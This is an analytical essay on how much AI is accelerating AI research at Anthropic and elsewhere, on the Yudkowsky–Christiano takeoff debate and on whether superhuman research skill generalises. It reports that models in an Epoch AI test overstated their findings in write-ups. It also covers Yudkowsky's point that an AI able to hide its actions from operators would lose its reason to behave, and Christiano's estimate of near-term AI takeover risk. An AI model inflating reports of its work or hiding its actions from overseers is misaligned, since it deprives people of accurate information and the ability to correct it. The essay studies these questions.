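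There are good reasons to discount self-reported speedups. In May, METR (2026) published a survey on how AI tools had changed people's work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. AI can greatly speed up tasks, including ones that people would not otherwise have bothered with. Earlier that month, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report, and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer choices.

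Honest answers can also be too high if people think mainly of the work that AI speeds up. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at 70 per cent of the job and no faster at the rest, such as deciding what is worth trying. A month's work then takes 0.3 + 0.7/12, or about 0.36 months, so the researcher is only about 2.8 times as fast overall.

Anthropic's records of computer code are harder data, but they measure something narrower. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the increase implies for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic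 model Kwa tried gives a research uplift above 2x from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the result depends mostly on the one about quality.

Some close observers had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was then providing an uplift of 4. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Either METR's finding is another surprise like those forecasters have had repeatedly since 2022, or something other than AI is inflating the figure.

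### More chips for experiments

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues for the second possibility. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later had doubts. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses to train its main models, but not in the compute it uses for experiments. Cotra's calculation assumes that growth in experiment compute did not speed up either.

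Tadepalli thinks that assumption is almost certainly wrong. If AI makes researchers much more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company would give them more chips. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no extra help.

This changes Cotra's result a great deal. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and both rise by the same factor, software progress speeds up by that factor too. An uplift of 2 to 3 is then enough to make software improve 2 to 3 times as fast, whereas Cotra's calculation required an uplift of 4 to 9.

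In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Greenblatt's model weights labour at 0.55 and experiment compute at 0.45, so when both grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55 per cent of their combined effect. Taking 55 per cent of the 80 per cent that METR attributed to AI gives 44 per cent.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether experiment compute grew this much. Extra chips for experiments have to come from new purchases, from training or from paying customers, and each source gets harder to draw on as a company takes more. But if Anthropic moved chips to its researchers because AI had made them more productive, AI caused the whole increase, and METR's 80 per cent may be right. How much of the speed-up comes from AI and how much from added compute matters more for what happens next, and the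 feedback equation is sensitive to it. A company can move chips from customers to researchers only until it runs out of chips to move, so a speed-up that depends on such transfers will fade unless the total supply grows faster or AI makes up the difference.

### What would a company give up to keep its AI?

Tadepalli also objects that a large uplift has consequences few researchers would accept. If the uplift were 7, as METR's estimate seemed to require in the earlier explainer, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI.

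These figures correspond to two rules. Making everyone 7 times faster has the same effect as having 7², or 49, times as many people, because extra people partly repeat one another's work. With Greenblatt's weights, it also has the same effect as having 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11, times as much experiment compute. The same rules give the other rows below.

| Labour uplift | Share of researchers it would be worth giving up | Share of experiment compute it would be worth giving up |
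|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 94% | 82% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

OpenAI has asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its compute. Both answers correspond to an uplift of about 1.3, which gives an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12 in Tadepalli's version of the model.

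Asking people about trade-offs is better than asking them how many times as productive AI makes them, because it has them compare AI with something whose value they know and doesn't suggest large numbers to them. Tadepalli suspects that people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive would never say it makes them 1,100 per cent more productive, though the two mean the same.

But the question compared new AI with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that could already do a good deal of programming. The 1.3 therefore measures less than a year's improvement in AI, and the uplift compared with having no AI must be larger. This only partly supports Cotra's figure, because METR's baseline period also included some help from AI. If GPT-5.2 gave an uplift of 2 over no AI, the latest models would give 2.6. For the latest models to give 10, GPT-5.2 would have had to give nearly 8, and hardly anyone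 believed at the time that it did. OpenAI may also get less out of its AI than Anthropic does, though the two companies' public models have been close in capability.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which seemed to have fallen behind by mid-2026 and then caught up with its Gemini 4 models. If better internal AI were the main driver of progress, the companies with the best AI should have pulled further ahead. This is suggestive evidence at most, because DeepMind has a lot of compute and talent, and its unreleased models may still be weaker than its rivals'.

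### One speed-up or two?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer on the LessWrong forum, offers a different explanation. In mid-to-late 2024, the score of the best AI models on Epoch AI's public index began to rise about twice as fast. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI's models, and it coincided with the company's first reasoning models, which are trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The scores of Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast.

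Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, its rate of progress should now stay roughly constant.

This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and the lower figure of 1.4 that METR got when it included other developers. But METR had more evidence than the index. It saw internal measures of progress and of bottlenecks, and still concluded that AI was the main reason the faster pace had lasted into October. METR is a careful evaluator, but it can't share that evidence, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust its reading.

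### Delegated work and faster progress

In September, Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its research AI carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a chart that sorts the work by level of automation. Some readers took the chart's rising lines as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected in a note that month that using AI for a task doesn't amount to automating it, because a person may still have to specify and check the work. He argued that even automating every task would not automate the whole process, since people also do essential, hard-to-describe work between tasks. And automating the whole process would not necessarily speed up progress. Narayanan noted that the highest level on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task,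 was still at zero.

Narayanan's main example is software. AI can now write nearly all of the code at many companies, but they still need programmers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are better off. A year earlier, many people expected that this level of automation would make output soar and programmers unnecessary. In science as a whole, Narayanan argues, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone relies on similar models and pursues similar ideas. Real progress can be recognized only in hindsight, so a research group can spend years increasing the wrong kind of output.

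METR's assessment, which came out about six weeks later, answers part of this. METR measured the models that Anthropic's research produced, as well as how much of the work AI did, and found that the models were improving faster. But it found this on well-specified tasks, where Narayanan expects AI to do well. Benchmarks don't measure most of the work that he thinks will remain with people. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

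### Tests of research skill

Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested AI on research directly. The most favourable to AI, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), measured research taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran them, so differences in programming skill could not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. AI efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

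If that result carries over to real projects, it weakens the objection that a shortage of chips will hold AI research back. A lab that needs fewer than half as many experiments to reach the same conclusion has, in effect, more than doubled its supply of chips for experiments.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested models on a harder problem, inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent one.

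Kirgis and colleagues came closest to testing a whole research project, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. On TasteVal's own trend, a model three months older than Opus 5.5 would have been only about 1.15 times as efficient as the best expert, so Kirgis and colleagues might have got better results in October. Model age is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because Epoch AI tested strong models and they fell far short.

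The models' tasks also differed. In TasteVal, the model started with a chosen problem and had to learn as much as possible from each experiment. In Epoch AI's test, it had to find an idea on its own, in a space where most ideas fail. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, it had to produce something that experts on the question would accept, without a score along the way to show whether it was succeeding. AI does worse when less of the problem is worked out for it in advance. METR's finding that none of the AI tests designed by models was useful fits this pattern.

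AI can speed up research several-fold without being able to do a whole project alone, if people choose the problems and judge the results while AI designs, runs and interprets the experiments. One researcher METR interviewed said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Research can then go only as fast as people can choose problems and judge results. Overstated write-ups slow them down further, since someone has to check every claim before building on it.

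### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct way to measure labour uplift is to randomly give some researchers better AI than others. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind. METR assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

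This is larger than the 1.3 implied by OpenAI's survey, which also compared newer AI with older. The task may explain the difference, since making a script run faster is well-specified programming with an obvious score, while the OpenAI researchers were considering their whole job. A better trial would use entire projects that last weeks, include a group without AI, and have experts grade the results without knowing who had used what. To run it, an AI company would have to slow down some of its own teams. Even having a few teams go back to a year-old model for a month would be much more informative than another survey.

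Monthly figures for how much compute Anthropic has used for experiments since early 2024 would be enough to test Tadepalli's first objection. If that use stayed on trend, Cotra's range remains 4 to 9, but if it has risen to twice its trend, the range falls to between 2 and 4.5. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute, although halfway through METR's visit it dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between improving its models and making them safe. Randomising compute allocations, as Ho and Whitfill suggested, would then show whether labour and experiments deserve equal weight.

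Data from other companies could help show whether Anthropic's speed-up came from AI assistance or was a late benefit of reasoning training. Reasoning models sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024. If AI assistance is now the main driver of progress, OpenAI's progress, including on unreleased models, should have sped up again in 2026, and Anthropic's should keep accelerating through 2027 as its AI improves. If nostalgebraist is right, we will see neither of these changes.

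## Does AI ability grow in steps or in jumps?

METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns the pace of progress, but even at a steady pace, AI might have little effect on the world until it passed some threshold, and then within weeks become too capable for people to control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than twenty years, expects such a leap. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard way of training language models on human feedback, expects AI to transform the world in stages before it surpasses people. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in an online chat, after Yudkowsky replied almost line by line to Christiano's 2018 essay.

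### A slope or a threshold

Christiano observes that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build a valuable machine, someone will probably finish a slightly worse one first. An AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would have an enormous effect on the economy and military power, so the world would already be changing fast when superintelligence arrived. Christiano thinks most past technologies fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

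He also expects heavy investment to make progress smoother. A small team can leap ahead in a neglected field because easy improvements are still available. That is much harder once rivals have spent hundreds of billions of dollars looking for them.

Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions of a technology come first but denies that they must have a large effect. A system may contain 95 per cent of its successor's technology but have far less than 10 per cent of its impact. He points out that nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Circumstances can also hold a precursor back. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would have good reason to behave, because its operators might catch it, but it would lose that reason if it could hide everything.

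Yudkowsky's main example of a jump is the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of the same machinery, yet only humans build power stations and spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a great deal that evolution had never tried to develop. AI companies, he argues, train their models to be useful and would already have made any easy change that made them far more so. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans prove that a small change to a brain can bring ability in a great many fields at once. The example shows that such designs exist, but it is much weaker evidence about whether developers who search for them every day would find them late and all at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that the example should not carry much weight.

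*Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018), published in the same month as Christiano's essay, introduced a collection of arguments for a jump near human-level AI. Grace did not find any of them very compelling, but suspected she was missing something, because many people who had studied the question disagreed. She also thought AI could take over the world without a jump, though this seemed less likely. Christiano's essay discusses similar arguments, and Yudkowsky answered it point by point.

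| Reason to expect a jump | Christiano's reply | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacks one essential idea | Few technologies have depended on a single idea, and AI has depended on them less than most | Nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane suggest otherwise |
| AI becomes general only past a threshold | Generality is so useful that developers will pay for it early, while AI is still weak in other ways | Perhaps, but a hundred times more compute could soon make that AI strong |
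| People can put powerful AI to use much faster | AI of middling power will take a middling time | Laws and bureaucracy cause most of the delay, and middling AI can't remove them |
| AI will improve itself | AI that is mediocre at this will come before AI that is great at it | The mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour |

On the last point, Yudkowsky draws a comparison with a nuclear pile, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, but if it is 1.001 times as large, the reaction keeps growing. After 10,000 generations, the first pile has about 1/22,000 of its original neutrons and the second has about 22,000 times its original number, although their multiplication factors differ by only 0.2 per cent.

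The comparison leaves out generation times, which Ord stresses. At a growth factor of 1.001 per generation, each doubling takes 693 generations. These pass quickly in a nuclear pile, but they would take more than 170 years if each generation were an AI that needed three months of training. Christiano adds that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, some earlier system could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

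### What each would count as evidence

Christiano named several things that would count against his view, including an AI product that went from almost no value to about $100 billion a year and a takeoff that began before AI had ever doubled the pace of AI research. Yudkowsky said that if the world economy grew by 10 per cent in a year, clearly because of AI, it would look like the start of Christiano's scenario.

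Yudkowsky did not predict sudden leaps in AI companies' income. He expected regulation to keep many products off the market until AI was powerful enough to bypass it, so he thought economic growth could stay on trend until the world ended. Ordinary growth is compatible with this view, which makes it hard to test in advance. Christiano complained that someone who claims to have foreseen events should be able to say beforehand what will happen.

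Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about past events. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as a break in the trend. Christiano attributes its leap to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers, and would check this by plotting playing strength against time or spending. In a follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano asked whether a graph of chess program quality would show a noticeable jump when neural networks arrived.

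Christiano guessed that OpenAI's Codex, then a new coding tool, would soon earn up to $10 million a year and that its revenue would then double annually. The leading AI companies' total revenue has recently grown about fourfold a year. Although that figure covers more than coding tools, it suggests that Christiano was right to expect steady growth but too cautious about its pace.

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one concrete test. As Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. They bet credibility, and a gold would double Yudkowsky's relative to Christiano's because he had given it twice the probability. Without a gold, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by a factor of only 92/84, or about 10 per cent.

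In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both scored 35 out of 42 and failed on the same problem. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether this met every condition of the bet, but Yudkowsky's forecast was plainly the better one. However, the result was not evidence of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that Google's system had already solved a fairly hard problem from the American olympiad by May, and that older models seemed close to doing so. Christiano underestimated how fast AI was improving, but he could still be right that the trend is smooth.

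### Jumps in past technologies

Both men appeal to history, but neither chose the cases in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which searched 38 trends in past technologies for sudden advances. It measured each advance by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to bring the same gain. Twenty trends had at least one jump worth ten years or more, and 15 had at least one worth a century or more. In all, 63 events produced 88 jumps of ten years or more, since one event can break several records.

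*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only ten events that clearly departed from the past trend and produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. It counts five more that were worth between ten and a hundred years. Many of the possible jumps were doubtful, often because the earlier trend was hard to establish.

Many of the jumps improved one feature of a technology but did little for its overall usefulness. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 40 kilometres into the air, roughly six times the previous record, but it had little military value. Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. The first nonstop aeroplane flight across the Atlantic greatly cut the record crossing time, because aeroplanes were already much faster than ships and had lacked only the range.

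AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its figures overstate how common jumps are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this by surveying 50 technologies, and judged that 12 had probably made a big jump. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the chance of a jump in AI might be as low as 5 per cent. He argued that nuclear weapons drew on entirely new physics, while nothing comparable is in sight for AI. Researchers have also worked on AI for decades, and Yudkowsky's claim requires a jump specifically near human level. Both figures are informal, but they suggest that jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

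Measuring jumps in years also works badly for a field that moves as fast as AI. If a measure grows by 1 per cent a year, doubling it overnight counts as a jump of 70 years. AI time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so a ten-year jump would take 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. An AI could go from well below human ability to far above it without qualifying for AI Impacts' list.

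### Skills that appear all at once

Language models provide more direct evidence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost all multi-digit sums wrong, while versions above a certain size did far better.

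Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates most of these jumps. A test that accepts only exact answers gives a model no credit for getting four out of five digits right. When they gave partial credit for near misses, the same models improved smoothly with size. They found that more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made jumps appear in image-recognition systems by choosing stricter ways to score them.

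Tasks with many steps have the same effect. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right with probability p, and one step doesn't affect the next, then

chance of success = p^20

In this invented example, accuracy per step rises by three percentage points every three months.

| Month | Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Task length at which success is 50 per cent |
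|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1% | 3.1 steps |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2% | 3.7 steps |
| 6 | 0.86 | 5% | 4.6 steps |
| 9 | 0.89 | 10% | 5.9 steps |
| 12 | 0.92 | 19% | 8.3 steps |
| 15 | 0.95 | 36% | 13.5 steps |
| 18 | 0.98 | 67% | 34.3 steps |

The agent's success rate takes nine months to rise from 1 to 10 per cent, then reaches 67 per cent in the next nine. The last column works like METR's time horizon, and it more than doubles in the final three months. Someone who needs the agent to succeed more than half the time would find it useless for 15 months and then suddenly worth using at the next release, even though its developers would have seen the same improvement every quarter.

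In practice, one step affects the next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested models on long, simple tasks. They confirmed that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes, but also found that models make more mistakes when the text they are working from includes their earlier ones, which makes long tasks harder than the formula implies. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes does better than the formula implies, so learning to do that could make the length of tasks it completes rise even more steeply.

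Other work from 2025 suggests that some jumps are real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, a model tended either to learn the skill or to miss it, with few results in between. The chance of learning the skill changed smoothly with model size, but a single series of increasingly large models could still show a sudden leap. A company that trains one very large model at a time might therefore see a skill appear abruptly, partly by luck, even with a fair scoring rule.

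AI's mathematical results in 2026 may be the most striking case of all-or-nothing scoring so far. A proof with a gap doesn't settle a problem, so AI systems could improve for years with little to show for it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. It is unclear whether the underlying ability rose smoothly, because failed attempts at open problems are hard to grade.

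Giving AI systems partial credit on tests produces a smoother measure of their ability, but this helps forecasters only if they know what level of that measure matters. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Christiano could therefore be right that ability grows smoothly, even if almost everyone experiences the sudden change Yudkowsky predicted.

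### Eight months of progress in two?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, but did not release it to the public. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis from that spring, examined how far the model had moved ahead of earlier ones. Anthropic's index of combined benchmark scores had been rising by 15.7 points a year. Anthropic calculated that if the trend changed at Opus 4.6, the index then rose by 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast. Two months of progress at that rate equals about 8.6 months at the old rate.

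The result depends heavily on where the trend is assumed to change. If it changed one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, progress sped up by a factor of only 1.86, so two months brought less than four months' worth of progress at the old rate. Scores read off Anthropic's graph show a gain of about 8 points, or roughly six months of progress at that rate.

Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI's usefulness would rise smoothly, in steps whose size depended on arbitrary decisions about when to release a model. A gain of 8 points in two months is about three times the old rate, but if Anthropic had finished the same model two months later, the rate would have been only about 1.5 times the old one.

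Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. Leaks described Mythos as the first of a larger class of models, so Anthropic may have made a one-off increase in training compute. But Greenblatt's rough estimate of that compute was about what the industry's long-run trend would predict. Naam recalculated the scores to match Epoch AI's public index and got a less impressive jump, though his figures may contain errors, according to the blog analysis. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it did not know whether the faster pace would last. The blog analysis concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

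METR's later figure of 1.9 times the old rate supports the smaller estimate. Mythos Preview seems to be somewhat above a trend that had already steepened in late 2025. Even the larger estimate is far smaller than the leap Yudkowsky has in mind, which would take AI past human control before anyone could train a successor.

### A new kind of algorithm

Even if language models improve steadily, superintelligence could arrive suddenly if it came from a different kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that language models will not lead to superintelligence but that an algorithm more like the brain's could. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to find. Once a system built around that core does anything impressive that language models can't, he expects that reaching superintelligence would take at most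 30 person-years of further research, perhaps on modest hardware. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario puts the equivalent gap at millions of person-years.

His reasoning is based on how the two kinds of system learn. A language model picks up much of its ability by imitating human writing, so it is useful long before it understands much. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go without studying human games. Most of the research would then go into making the system work at all. Developers could also draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers if they got stuck.

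Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of AI research speed-ups appear above, answered with a version of Christiano's argument. An early brain-like system would be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing as a brain to match a top expert. Companies would run it on their largest clusters and combine it with language models. It would be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, yet the models took years to develop.

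Go gives some support to both steps and jumps. A single training run can take a Go program from strong human play to better than the best human in about a day. But Greenblatt estimates that a strongly superhuman program takes 30 to 300 times as much compute as one that matches a skilled player, if developers choose the best model for each compute budget. He also notes that older Go programs were already fairly strong. If language models are like those older programs, as Byrnes suggested, they will do a good deal of human work before anything replaces them.

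Whether ability jumps depends largely on how much hardware the first working version needs. If it already fills a company's largest cluster, finding 300 times more compute would take years, and Greenblatt's gradual path is likely. If it runs on 300 chips, a company with 100,000 could provide 300 times more compute at once. Better language models could also speed up the research. If they did the work of 1,000 researchers, 30 person-years of research would take 11 days, apart from time spent waiting for experiments. Nobody has built a system of the kind Byrnes describes, so his estimate rests on his understanding of how the brain works, and evidence about language models can't refute it.

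### A gradualist's warning

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November 2026 (Patel, 2026), Christiano warned of a severe risk that AI would take over within 6 to 12 months. He put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions that would slow them. If development did not slow, he saw perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, which leaves a later arrival more likely than not. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

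Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Mowshowitz worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Christiano's forecast is consistent with gradualism. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. In the 2021 debate, Christiano predicted that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research. Only as an illustration, he suggested that the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, which adds up to 12 months. METR found that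 AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the first doubling Christiano described. AI's contribution at Anthropic remains in dispute, but a smooth process that had reached that stage could be over within a year.

Such a fast finish would probably not count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the world economy would not have time to double over four years first. Soon after the debate with Yudkowsky, Astral Codex Ten reported that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

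## Would an AI superhuman at research soon be superhuman at everything?

Forecasters who expect a very fast finish usually assume that once AI outdoes people at AI research, it will soon outdo them at everything else. In the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, only months may separate a Superhuman AI Researcher from Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Tadepalli objects that METR's study of Anthropic can't support this part of the forecast, because it covered only progress towards automating AI research. The study therefore gives no reason to change their minds to people who already expected progress to stall between the two milestones. Tadepalli finds a stall plausible but takes no firm position.

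### The case for a quick step

Patel (2026) thinks the step would be quick and, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points to the history of the field. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it worked just as well for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models then became useful in many other fields. An AI that was good only at inventing better learning methods could therefore still improve AI at all kinds of tasks.

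Patel's example is GPT-6, which can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. It is far from general, but it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as was made in the six or so years between those two models.

Better AI also needs better training data, which experts in each field might have to supply. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating it artificially. People who know only machine learning can do that work, so an AI that knows only machine learning might do it too. But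 pretraining uses text that other people have already written, and many kinds of skilled work leave little text behind.

In a November 2026 debate on Patel's podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that AI might instead get round this by learning from fewer examples. Today's models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, but Kokotajlo expects this weakness to disappear fairly quickly once research speeds up. AI could then learn flexibly from all sorts of experience and pick up a job much as a new employee does, so a shortage of data would hardly matter. Paul Christiano argued in a separate interview with Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it.

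Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* treats this as a basic division between two pictures of the future. In one, that of *AI 2027*, superintelligence develops in relative isolation in a laboratory. In the other, researchers learn what to build next from how people use the last version, so progress can't get far ahead of use.

### Fields without a score

Doubts about a quick step from superhuman research to superhuman everything mostly concern work that is hard to score. Cindy Wu argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning fuzzy goals into measures that an AI can't cheat. Patel replies that good general measures already exist. Researchers could measure how long an AI takes to master a video game it has never seen, or check whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. These would be good tests of learning, which current models do badly. But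 an AI that passed them would still need a way to find out whether an editor, a manager or a diplomat had done a good job, which may take months to become clear.

Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace AI would take eight years to match the best film editors. If machine-learning research alone could close the whole gap, making that research ten times as fast would cut the wait to under ten months. If closing half the gap required people to collect examples and judgements of editing at today's speed, the wait would be at least four years, however fast the research went. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the experts at virtually everything, so its arrival date depends on the slowest fields.

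Many researchers at AI companies think AI will soon do their jobs better than they can. Nathan Lambert, the language-model researcher who expects friction in self-improvement, suggests in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that this is because they are watching AI's engineering skills improve very fast. He agrees that models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. He also thinks AI could automate pretraining research in two or three years, at least the part that involves choosing designs and data for the current kind of model. AI agents can keep improving the speed and cost of running a model because both are easy to measure, and he expects the cost of a given level of ability to fall almost exponentially.

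Yet Lambert doesn't think this will make models "dramatically different in nature". He expects much of the near-term progress to come from running existing tools for longer, and thinks AI may gain no economically valuable superhuman skills outside mathematics and programming. If he is right, a company could have something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher for years without getting Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

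However, models can become far more capable while remaining the same kind of system. GPT-3 and GPT-6 are both language models, and only GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem. Lambert's account of the data trade gives some support to each side. AI companies buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning from outside suppliers, some of which now have revenue of $100 million or even $1 billion. Many researchers think much of what the companies buy is poor, but the companies still get a clear return on it. They would be unlikely to spend so much if data from other fields were easy to get. But Lambert thinks many of the tasks' faults are fixable, and an AI that could build good practice tasks would remove much of the constraint on data.

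### Ege Erdil's reasons for a later date

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued the other side in the debate with Kokotajlo. His median date for full automation is 2040. He said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research with no extra chips and little new real-world data. To produce something like ten years of progress in six months, this feedback loop would have to continue while efficiency rose by many powers of ten. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but he thinks there is too little evidence to expect it.

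*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, notes on an earlier discussion he took part in, gives broader reasons. AI had improved slowly at acting on its own initiative, at common sense and at routine physical work. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often struggle with what people find easy and do well at what people find hard. Animals evolved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while people have done formal mathematics for only a few thousand. If long evolution is a sign of hidden complexity, AI's success at mathematics is little evidence of how close it is to managing a kitchen.

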